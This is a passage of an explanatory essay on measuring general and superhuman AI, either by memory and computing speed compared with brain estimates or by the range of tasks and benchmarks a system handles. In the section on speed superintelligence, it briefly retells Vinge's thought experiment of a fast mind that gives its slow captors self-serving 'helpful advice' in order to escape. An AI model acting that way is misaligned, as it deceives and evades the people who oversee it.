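# Measuring general and superhuman AI: memory and speed, or the range of tasks a system can do

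## What AGI and ASI mean, and two ways to measure them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning or calculating. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than people across nearly all such tasks. There are two main ways to measure how close a system comes to AGI or ASI. People can look at the resources it runs on, chiefly its memory and speed, or at the range of tasks it can perform.

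Researchers set different thresholds for AGI and ASI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms even large groups of experts in almost every field. Both terms require breadth. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, but each is superhuman in only one domain, so the report counts neither as ASI.

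Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that how broad a system is and how good it is are separate matters. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but not very good. In everyday use, people often confuse the two ideas. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say “AGI” when they mean ASI, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

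People disagree about whether AGI already exists, and the disagreement is at least as much about what the term means as about what the systems can do. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its model Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already said in 2023 that AGI existed, because the language models of that time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, still doesn't apply the term to systems that have to take in the whole internet to learn.

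"Super Intelligence" also has a different, official meaning in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers everything that US law already classed as AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the statute, which applies to any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. A spam filter fits that description. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

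A bill from two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, uses a definition much closer to the usual sense. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applies "artificial superintelligence" to systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and also to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because a system only has to match people to meet the first criterion, that criterion would cover much of what Genewein and colleagues call AGI.

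### Why IQ does not carry over

The familiar number for human intelligence is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A modern IQ score states a person's rank among other people. The test's publisher tries the questions on a sample of people, sets the average result at 100, and scales the rest so that one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread, equals 15 points. The scaling assumes a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve on which most people sit near the middle and the numbers thin out quickly towards either end. The distance of a score from the average, in standard deviations, is then

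z = (IQ − 100) / 15

and the curve gives the share of people who score that high or higher.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

Roughly 8.3 billion people are alive, so an IQ of 195 is about the rank of the highest scorer on Earth. An IQ of 200 would occur once in a population nine times as large. An IQ of 300 can be calculated as a one-in-10^40 event, but no living person has that rank.

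Test publishers stop well short of this. The Differential Ability Scales, a set of tests for children, are based on a sample of 3,480 children and have a maximum score of 170. By the figures in the table, a sample of that size should contain about five children at 145 or higher and most likely none at 160 or higher, so scores at the top of the scale are extrapolated. IQ points also only rank people, so a person at 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person at 70.

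The neuroscientist Ken Mogi (2025) argues in *How to measure the intelligence of AGI and/or ASI* that IQ cannot apply to an AI far removed from humans, because IQ assumes a Gaussian (normal) distribution and expresses distance from its mean.

A language model can take an IQ test and score, say, 130. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that if we treat this score as the model's intelligence, the model would be about as intelligent as a person who scored 130. It also notes that a rise from 50 to 55 might be a significant improvement for an AI agent, even though the gap looks small on the human scale.

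Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject the step from score to trait. Strap a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, they write, and it may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their technical argument starts from the way psychologists model the answer to a test question:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on the question, and ξ is the hidden trait, such as intelligence. The factor λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, α is a fixed offset and ε is noise. Psychologists estimate these values from human answers. To compare two groups on the same test, they need *measurement invariance*, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If λ differs between people and language models, equal scores no longer indicate equal levels of the trait. Sühr and colleagues examine a personality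 test and find that invariance fails. For intelligence tests, their argument shows only that invariance can't be assumed without checking.

Intelligence tests may be misleading too. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points out that language models learn from text that includes many similar tests and the material that test designers drew on, so memorization alone could produce a high score. A machine's abilities may also be much more uneven than a person's. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent IQ-test result does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond the test. For the same reason, an odd mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

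### What a system has and what it does

Two alternatives to IQ are to measure a system's memory and speed, or the range of tasks it can do. Memory and speed are physical quantities, so an engineer can state them for any machine without first testing a sample of humans, and they remain meaningful however large they get. A list of tasks lacks these advantages, but it is much closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

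Mogi wrote that vast memory and fast calculation count towards intelligence but are "not the essential part" of it. He thought it would help to define AGI and ASI by the range of tasks they can do, but that people may be unable to conceive of every task that matters.

Memory and speed alone don't show that a system has general ability. An ordinary laptop multiplies faster than any person and stores more text than anyone could memorize, yet for decades such computers could not summarize a letter. A list of tasks, in turn, is limited by what the people writing it can think of. Anyone who tried in 1900 to list all the mental work worth doing would have left out debugging software, and a list written today presumably has similar gaps. These gaps are a bigger problem for measuring ASI than AGI, because a human-level system by definition does roughly what people do, and people can name most of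 that.

Mogi placed his hope in instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources. He also wanted to define AGI and ASI in terms of embodied cognition, thought that depends on having a body. His post is four short paragraphs long and does not turn either idea into a test.

The two measures can give different results for the same system. Ben Goertzel, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra does nothing he could not do on his own, but does it faster. By his account, Astra is ahead of him in speed but not in the range of tasks it can do.

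### The units

Memory is measured in bits and bytes. A bit is either 0 or 1. A byte is eight bits, which can represent 256 different values, and one letter of English text takes up about one byte. A gigabyte is a billion bytes. A language model stores mostly parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes.

Calculation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the plural and "FLOPS" for the rate. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

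Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. Inference compute is the number that go into running the finished model on a task. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for every token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

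- training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP
- one answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP

The training run takes as much compute as 30 billion such answers. The chip in the last example would need 190 years to complete it, and 10,000 of those chips at full speed would need a week. After training, the owner can choose how much compute to use on each question, and can increase it by letting the model reason at length or by running many copies at once. A figure for the compute behind a system therefore means little unless we know whether it refers to training or to answering questions.

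The basic tool for measuring the range of tasks a system can do is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The choice of tasks affects the score. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average over all questions therefore counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, though nobody has shown that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

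To tell from a benchmark score whether a system is better than people, researchers need a human baseline, the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70%, according to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. A model that scores 60% falls below that baseline but would very probably beat a random sample of adults. Romero and colleagues conclude that any claim of "human level" depends on the benchmark and on the people sampled. Often those people are whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers, mostly from rich Western countries.

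The human baseline also shifts over time because, as Genewein and colleagues observe, people with better education and better tools can do more. IQ scores, for example, rose through much of the twentieth century, and publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition of a test.

### Definitions and indicators

A definition of AGI states what AGI is, while an indicator is something that tends to go with it. For example, fever is a useful indicator of infection but does not define it.

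Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon, who developed an early intelligence test in France, looked for indicators of intelligence such as memory, language skills and the ability to follow directions. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* recounts that later tests kept the same method, scoring behaviour that is easy to mark and correlates with intelligence, such as the number of different words a person uses. Someone can raise that number by memorising a word list without becoming more intelligent, which makes the number a misleading indicator in that case.

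*On the universal definition of intelligence* distinguishes the claim that an IQ score is intelligence from the weaker claim that it approximates intelligence. Under the weaker claim, a being that cannot take the test has no score but may still be intelligent. Most benchmark results are also approximations, because a definition by tasks covers everything a system can do, while a benchmark tests a sample of hundreds or thousands of items.

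Training compute is a poor definition of AGI but can be a useful indicator of a model's capabilities. It can't define AGI because a company could use 10^25 operations just to multiply random numbers. Still, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Large training runs have tended to produce the most capable models, and a developer can estimate the compute before anyone has tested the model. The indicator becomes less reliable over time, however, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three per year. If that rate holds, then after three years a developer can match what once took 10^25 FLOP with about a twenty-seventh of that compute, far below the threshold.

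## Comparing computers with the brain's memory and speed

The human brain has general intelligence, with a volume of about 1.5 litres and a power use of about 20 watts. This is the best reason to measure AI by memory and speed. If a computer can in principle do any cognitive task that a brain can, then some finite amount of memory and speed is enough for general intelligence, and researchers can estimate that amount by studying the brain. Engineers can then compare the estimate with any computer, including one that nobody has programmed yet.

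The brain and the computer can be compared on memory and speed even if they work differently. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained that a digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Turing did not think the mind was strictly a machine of this kind, but his test, the imitation game, only required the computer to match a person's behaviour. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which.

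Turing defined a machine's storage capacity, in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits. The Manchester computer of the time had about 2^165,000 possible states, so its capacity was about 165,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes.

Turing expected that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with a capacity of about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favoured the low end, and thought that most of this storage held visual impressions and very little was used for higher thinking. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits.

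Speed worried him less. The parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, so he thought faster machines were probably unnecessary. The main problem was the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

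He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it.

### Scaling up from the retina

Turing gave little argument for his figure of 10^9 bits. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, based his estimate on a piece of nervous tissue whose job computers could already do. The retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and calculated as follows:

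- one image: 10^6 detections × 100 instructions = 10^8 instructions
- ten images per second: 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- a brain 100,000 times as large as the retina: 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec scaled by size, but he also put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. Scaling by neurons multiplies the retina's figure by only 1,000, which gives 10^12 instructions per second. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the calculation in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and found that the factor could be anywhere from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Applying that range to Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15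 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can also anticipate motion, adjust to different lighting, and signal when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith estimated that newer neural networks for predicting the retina's output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling this range up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He gave these numbers little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

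Moravec estimated the brain's memory from its number of synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals to each other. He assumed that the brain has 10^14 synapses and that each stores about a byte, for a total of 10^14 bytes.

The two results fit a pattern that Moravec had noticed in computers, whose memory and speed had grown roughly in proportion. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second, while the supercomputers of 1990 had about a billion of each. Dividing memory by speed gives roughly the time a machine takes to run once through everything it stores. One megabyte per MIPS gives one second. The original Macintosh of 1984, with an eighth of a megabyte and half a MIPS, had a ratio of a quarter of a second. It seemed fast but could run only small programs. A later Macintosh with the same speed but four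 megabytes had a ratio of eight seconds, and Moravec called it intolerably slow. He thought the ratio stayed constant because customers kept asking whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory.

Moravec's figures also give one second for the brain. This agreement is weak evidence for either his memory figure or his speed figure, since he simply assumed one byte per synapse, and a different way of scaling up the retina would have changed the speed a hundredfold.

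Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec rated Deep Blue's special-purpose chips at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. But nobody had measured what share of his brain Kasparov used, so Moravec could have explained a win by a machine a tenth as powerful in the same way.

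### Counting signals between neurons

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's speed from the signals that cross its synapses:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

Bostrom, a philosopher, rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. He treated it as close to an upper limit because the brain seems highly redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together to make one signal stand out from the noise. He thought the requirement might fall to Moravec's 10^14 if programmers could replace each group of a thousand neurons with something simpler.

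The result depends heavily on how often neurons fire. Carlsmith considered 0.1 to 1 times per second most plausible, rather than 100. At those rates, Bostrom's calculation gives only 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 bits per second.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does. He relied most on the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it takes to model the signals between cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which together receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals each second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for modeling whether it fires, which gives the same range across 10^11 neurons. He thought learning would probably fit within that range too, and that other processes, such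 as slower chemical signals, would add little to the total even if they matter to how people think.

The functional method, which is Moravec's approach, takes the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Besides the retina, Carlsmith tried the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. People recognize roughly ten images per second. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, so it can match that rate with about 10^10 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and it is hard to say what share of its work such a network does.

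The limit method uses the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If each FLOP corresponds to at least one erasure, the brain can't do more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, but he expected the true requirement to be below the limit. The communication method is based on how much information the parts of the brain send each other. Carlsmith described it only briefly and did not check the estimates.

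Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. The narrower range of 10^13 to 10^17 comes from the mechanistic method alone. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he adds that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures.

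These are estimates of how much computing power is enough to match the brain's abilities. Carlsmith compares the task to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, a computer slower than the brain might still match its abilities.

### How much a person remembers

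Estimates of human memory differ even more. Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research and not the physicist above, set synapses aside in 1986 and worked from memory experiments. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes his method. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the experiments compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky guesses. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided it by the time spent studying. For every kind of material, people retained about two bits per second. Over 70 years of 16-hour days:

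2 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 70 years ≈ 2.9 × 10^9 bits

That is about 370 megabytes. Merkle rounds the total to somewhat over 10^9 bits, the same order of magnitude as Turing's figure for the imitation game.

The figure is low partly because Landauer counted only the information a person needs to pass the test. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that he arrived at 10 to 14 bits per item. That may be enough to recognize a picture but is far too little to redraw it. Merkle points out that Landauer also left out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer replied to a critic with a paper titled *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

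Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar estimate for language alone. They assumed that an English speaker knows about 40,000 words and idioms, and that it takes about 300 bits to specify the meaning of each one, which makes 12 million bits. Information about how words sound and how common they are brings the total to about 12.5 million bits, and grammar adds only about 700. Their estimates range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, so even the highest is about five megabytes.

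Counting synapses gives a much larger number. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured synapses in a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. Larger synapses are stronger, so the researchers could use size as a measure of strength. They looked for pairs of synapses that connect the same two neurons and so have received the same signals. The two members of each pair were almost identical in size, typically differing by about 8%. The sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. With so little variation within pairs, at least 26 sizes could be told apart within that range:

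log2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse

Some later writers have misread this figure. For example, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites it as 4.7 distinguishable *states* per synapse, which would be only about 2.2 bits.

If human synapses are like those in the rat hippocampus, 10^14 of them store 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 6 × 10^13 bytes. This is a little over half of Moravec's figure and hundreds of thousands of times Landauer's. Synapses store whatever the brain uses to see, move and keep the body running, possibly with many duplicates, while Landauer measured what people could show they had learned. Copying a brain would therefore take the larger amount of memory, but a machine that only has to remember as many facts as a person may need only the smaller amount.

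### How fast a person acts

The brain's speed also depends on what one measures. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. According to the review *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, this figure is an average over activities such as typing, reading, memorizing digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

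A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that an action counts toward this rate only if it changes the result. Pressing a key harder does not count, because the text stays the same.

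The senses take in information about a hundred million times faster than the 10 bits per second that a typist produces. The six million cones in one eye, the cells that detect colour, each produce about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. The typist's brain turns this input into keystrokes, and the figure of 10 bits per second doesn't measure the processing this takes.

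Moravec pointed out that people manage even less, under one instruction per second, when they carry out a computer's instructions one by one. A person's speed is therefore 10^14 operations per second if measured by the computing power needed to imitate the brain, 10 bits per second if measured by the information in behaviour, and less than one instruction per second if measured by how fast the person can imitate a computer. Even the computers of 1950 were far faster than people by the last measure.

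### One AI chip against the brain

By Sharma's figures, Nvidia's B200, a chip used to train and run AI models, draws about one kilowatt and performs up to 4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so its peak speed is about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That peak is for 16-bit numbers, and for models in which the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Without this shortcut the peak is about half as high, and in practice the chip often runs well below it. The B200 has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory (roughly 2 × 10^11 bytes), which a language model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters would fill.

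| What the brain figure measures | Brain | B200 compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, scaled up from the retina | 10^14 instructions/s | 40 times as fast |
| Speed, Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 FLOP/s | 4 times as fast |
| Speed, Bostrom's upper limit | 10^17 operations/s | 1/25 as fast |
| Memory, one byte per synapse | 10^14 bytes | 1/500 as much |
| Memory, 4.7 bits per synapse | 6 × 10^13 bytes | 1/300 as much |
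| Memory, what people retain | 10^9 bits (1.25 × 10^8 bytes) | 1,600 times as much |

By Moravec's figures, the chip is faster than a brain but has far too little memory to match one. Storing 10^14 bytes would take 500 chips. Together they would draw half a megawatt and perform up to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the speed he thought necessary.

The constant ratio of memory to speed that Moravec found in older computers does not hold for the B200. Dividing its memory by its speed gives 50 microseconds instead of one second. Reading all of its memory once would take longer, 25 milliseconds, because the chip reads only about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second. Unless it reuses each number many times after reading it, most of its arithmetic units are idle.

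In 1998 Bostrom relied on the same ratio. He expected speed to be the main obstacle to simulating a brain, and memory to be no harder to supply. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that simulations of mammal brains are now limited by memory and the connections between chips, and that processing power is no longer the main obstacle. In an earlier example given by Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the synapses in his brain simulation. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

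These limits apply to simulating a brain, and an AI system that works differently may need much less memory. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 × 10^12 bytes, a fiftieth of Moravec's figure, and models of that size can already write essays and software.

### Counting brain-equivalents

Some researchers use the same arithmetic to express the world's computing power as a number of human brains. Sharma starts from the electricity that data centres used in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts. Dividing by 1.3 removes the share that goes to cooling and other overheads. Sharma then assumes that AI accounts for 5% to 30% of the rest, and that AI hardware in real use performs 10^12 FLOP per joule:

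- at 5%: 0.05 × 4.7 × 10^10 / 1.3 × 10^12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s
- at 30%: 0.30 × 4.7 × 10^10 / 1.3 × 10^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s

If a brain is equivalent to 10^16 FLOP/s, this comes to between 180,000 and 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Sharma gives a range of 10^5 to 10^7 to allow for uncertainty about the brain. Later in the same paper, Sharma puts the present supply at "tens of millions", which doesn't follow from this calculation. That number matches Sharma's figure for a world that devotes 1% of its energy to AI, which would be about four times the energy all data centres used in 2024.

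Sharma describes the brain-equivalent as a rough yardstick and does not claim that 10^16 FLOP/s reproduces a human mind. The totals are also upper limits on what the hardware could do, and much of the world's computing is used for things like video and payments. The choice of brain estimate matters most, because with Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, the same hardware equals anywhere from 18,000 to 1.1 billion brains.

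Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, forecasts the number of "digital minds", meaning AI systems with several traits that might make people consider their interests, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. Shiller separately forecasts how many such systems people will want as friends, assistants or workers, and how many the world's chips could run. Hundreds of millions could exist by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though Shiller warns that the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude.

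These totals can't be compared with Sharma's, because Shiller counts the roles that systems fill. If one group of chips runs a hundred different virtual friends, Shiller counts a hundred minds, however little computing each uses. Shiller expects the number to depend more on how many such systems people want than on the supply of chips.

### Hardware without software

All these comparisons are limited because hardware does nothing without software, as Carlsmith accepts. His 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of the processing speed that would be enough to run a mind once somebody has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. The figure can show whether a lack of processing speed is likely to be the obstacle to building an intelligent computer, but not whether a particular computer is intelligent or when an intelligent one will arrive.

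Moravec made the stronger claim that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive. He observed that from 1960 to 1990 AI researchers moved to cheaper and cheaper computers, so the power behind a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly that of an insect. When that power began to rise in the 1990s, machines started to read text, recognize speech and drive cars. This fits his claim, but programming methods improved over the same years, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the progress came from faster hardware.

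For systems that learn, producing the software depends partly on hardware. As Carlsmith notes, training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so the amount of training compute matters as well as the speed of the finished system. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Training an AI system may take more than that, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution produced, while a language model starts training from random numbers.

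## Superintelligence as more speed, more memory and more copies

Suppose someone creates the right software, and a computer runs a mind about as capable as a person's. On one view, that mind needs only better hardware to become superintelligent. Its owner can run it faster, give it more memory, or start copies of it on other machines. Engineers can measure each of these changes, so if the view is correct, the resource measure works for ASI as well as for AGI.

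In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does, to show what speed alone might achieve. Each minute of their time gives him almost two years to think, so he could eventually offer them "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity".

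### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and adding members or organizing them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, adds that it must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom explains quality by comparing people with other animals and with people who lack a particular mental ability.

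*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, uses the simpler comparison of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence would be especially good at different tasks, which the guide calls its "direct reach". But he expected that any of them could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" would be the same. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a mind of higher quality.

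### Neurons and processors

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage in which Bostrom compares the brain's hardware with a computer's:

| | Brain | Computer | Computer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak switching rate | 200 times per second | 2 billion times per second | 10 million times |
| Signal speed | up to 120 m/s | 300 million m/s (light) | 2.5 million times |
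| Working memory | four or five chunks | no direct equivalent | probably large |
| Long-term storage | about a billion bits | about 100 billion bits (cheap smartphone) | about 100 times |

The factor of ten million applies to single components, so it does not mean that a computer could run a whole mind ten million times as fast as a brain. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses before it fires, and a processor needs many steps to imitate that. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one B200 chip has the computing power of about four brains.

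The switching rate matters most for tasks with a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A neuron can fire at most 100 times in half a second, so anything the brain does in that time takes a chain of roughly 100 steps or fewer. A 2 GHz processor goes through a billion cycles in the same time. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, which works well for recognizing a face but badly for long division.

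Signal speed limits how large a mind can be. If a signal has to travel between two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, the parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart in a brain, or 1,500 kilometres apart if they communicate by light. Bostrom compares a system of that larger size to a dwarf planet.

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind at one time. It is measured in chunks, which are single meaningful items such as a word or a familiar date. Bostrom warns against comparing working memory directly with a computer's RAM, but suggests that a mind with more of it might grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work out piece by piece.

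His figure for long-term storage is the weakest of the four. It is close to Landauer's estimate of what people can show they remember, but by estimates based on synapses, a brain has far more storage than a cheap smartphone.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which increase with more computing power. Most of them concern speed, memory or copying:

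| Advantage | What it allows | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or following more lines of thought at once | Speed |
| Working memory and memorization | Keeping more in mind, and memorizing large parts of the internet | Memory |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer | Helps with all three |
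| Lossless replication | Copying a mind together with everything it has learned | Copying |
| Sharing of experience | Letting many copies learn from what each one does | Copying and memory |

Substrate independence means that a program does not depend on the particular machine it runs on. Unlike a person, who can't move to a faster brain, an AI system can move to newer, faster chips and keep everything it has learned.

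Copying a program saves the time people spend on education. Bostrom notes that a copy has all the skills of the original, while a child starts out knowing nothing of what its parents learned. He also expects copies that share a goal to avoid many of the conflicts that slow human organizations.

Copies can keep learning from each other. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that combine their records every hour. Each copy would then gain access to a billion hours of experience, or about 114,000 years, every hour. Copies of the same neural network can also share what they learn more directly. During training, each copy calculates how its parameters should change, and the system can average these changes and apply the result to every copy. Systems with different designs can't do this so easily, because the same parameter plays a different role in each. Genewein and colleagues add that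 an agent sometimes can't learn to make good decisions from records of another agent's actions alone.

More speed may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can speak only a few words per second has to summarize and guess what the listener already knows. A machine that exchanges huge amounts of data may never need to develop such abstractions, or may develop very different ones. Models trained on human writing seem able to use human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this solves the problem.

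### The supply of copies

The world's hardware capacity for running AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Three years of growth at that rate would allow almost a hundred times as many copies of the same kind of agent to run (4.6^3 ≈ 97), though Epoch expects growth to slow.

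Raw computing power grew only 2.6 times in the same year. The estimate for agents rose faster because it uses an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, turned hardware into working hours. They used expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, a little over four times as long as a full-time employee:

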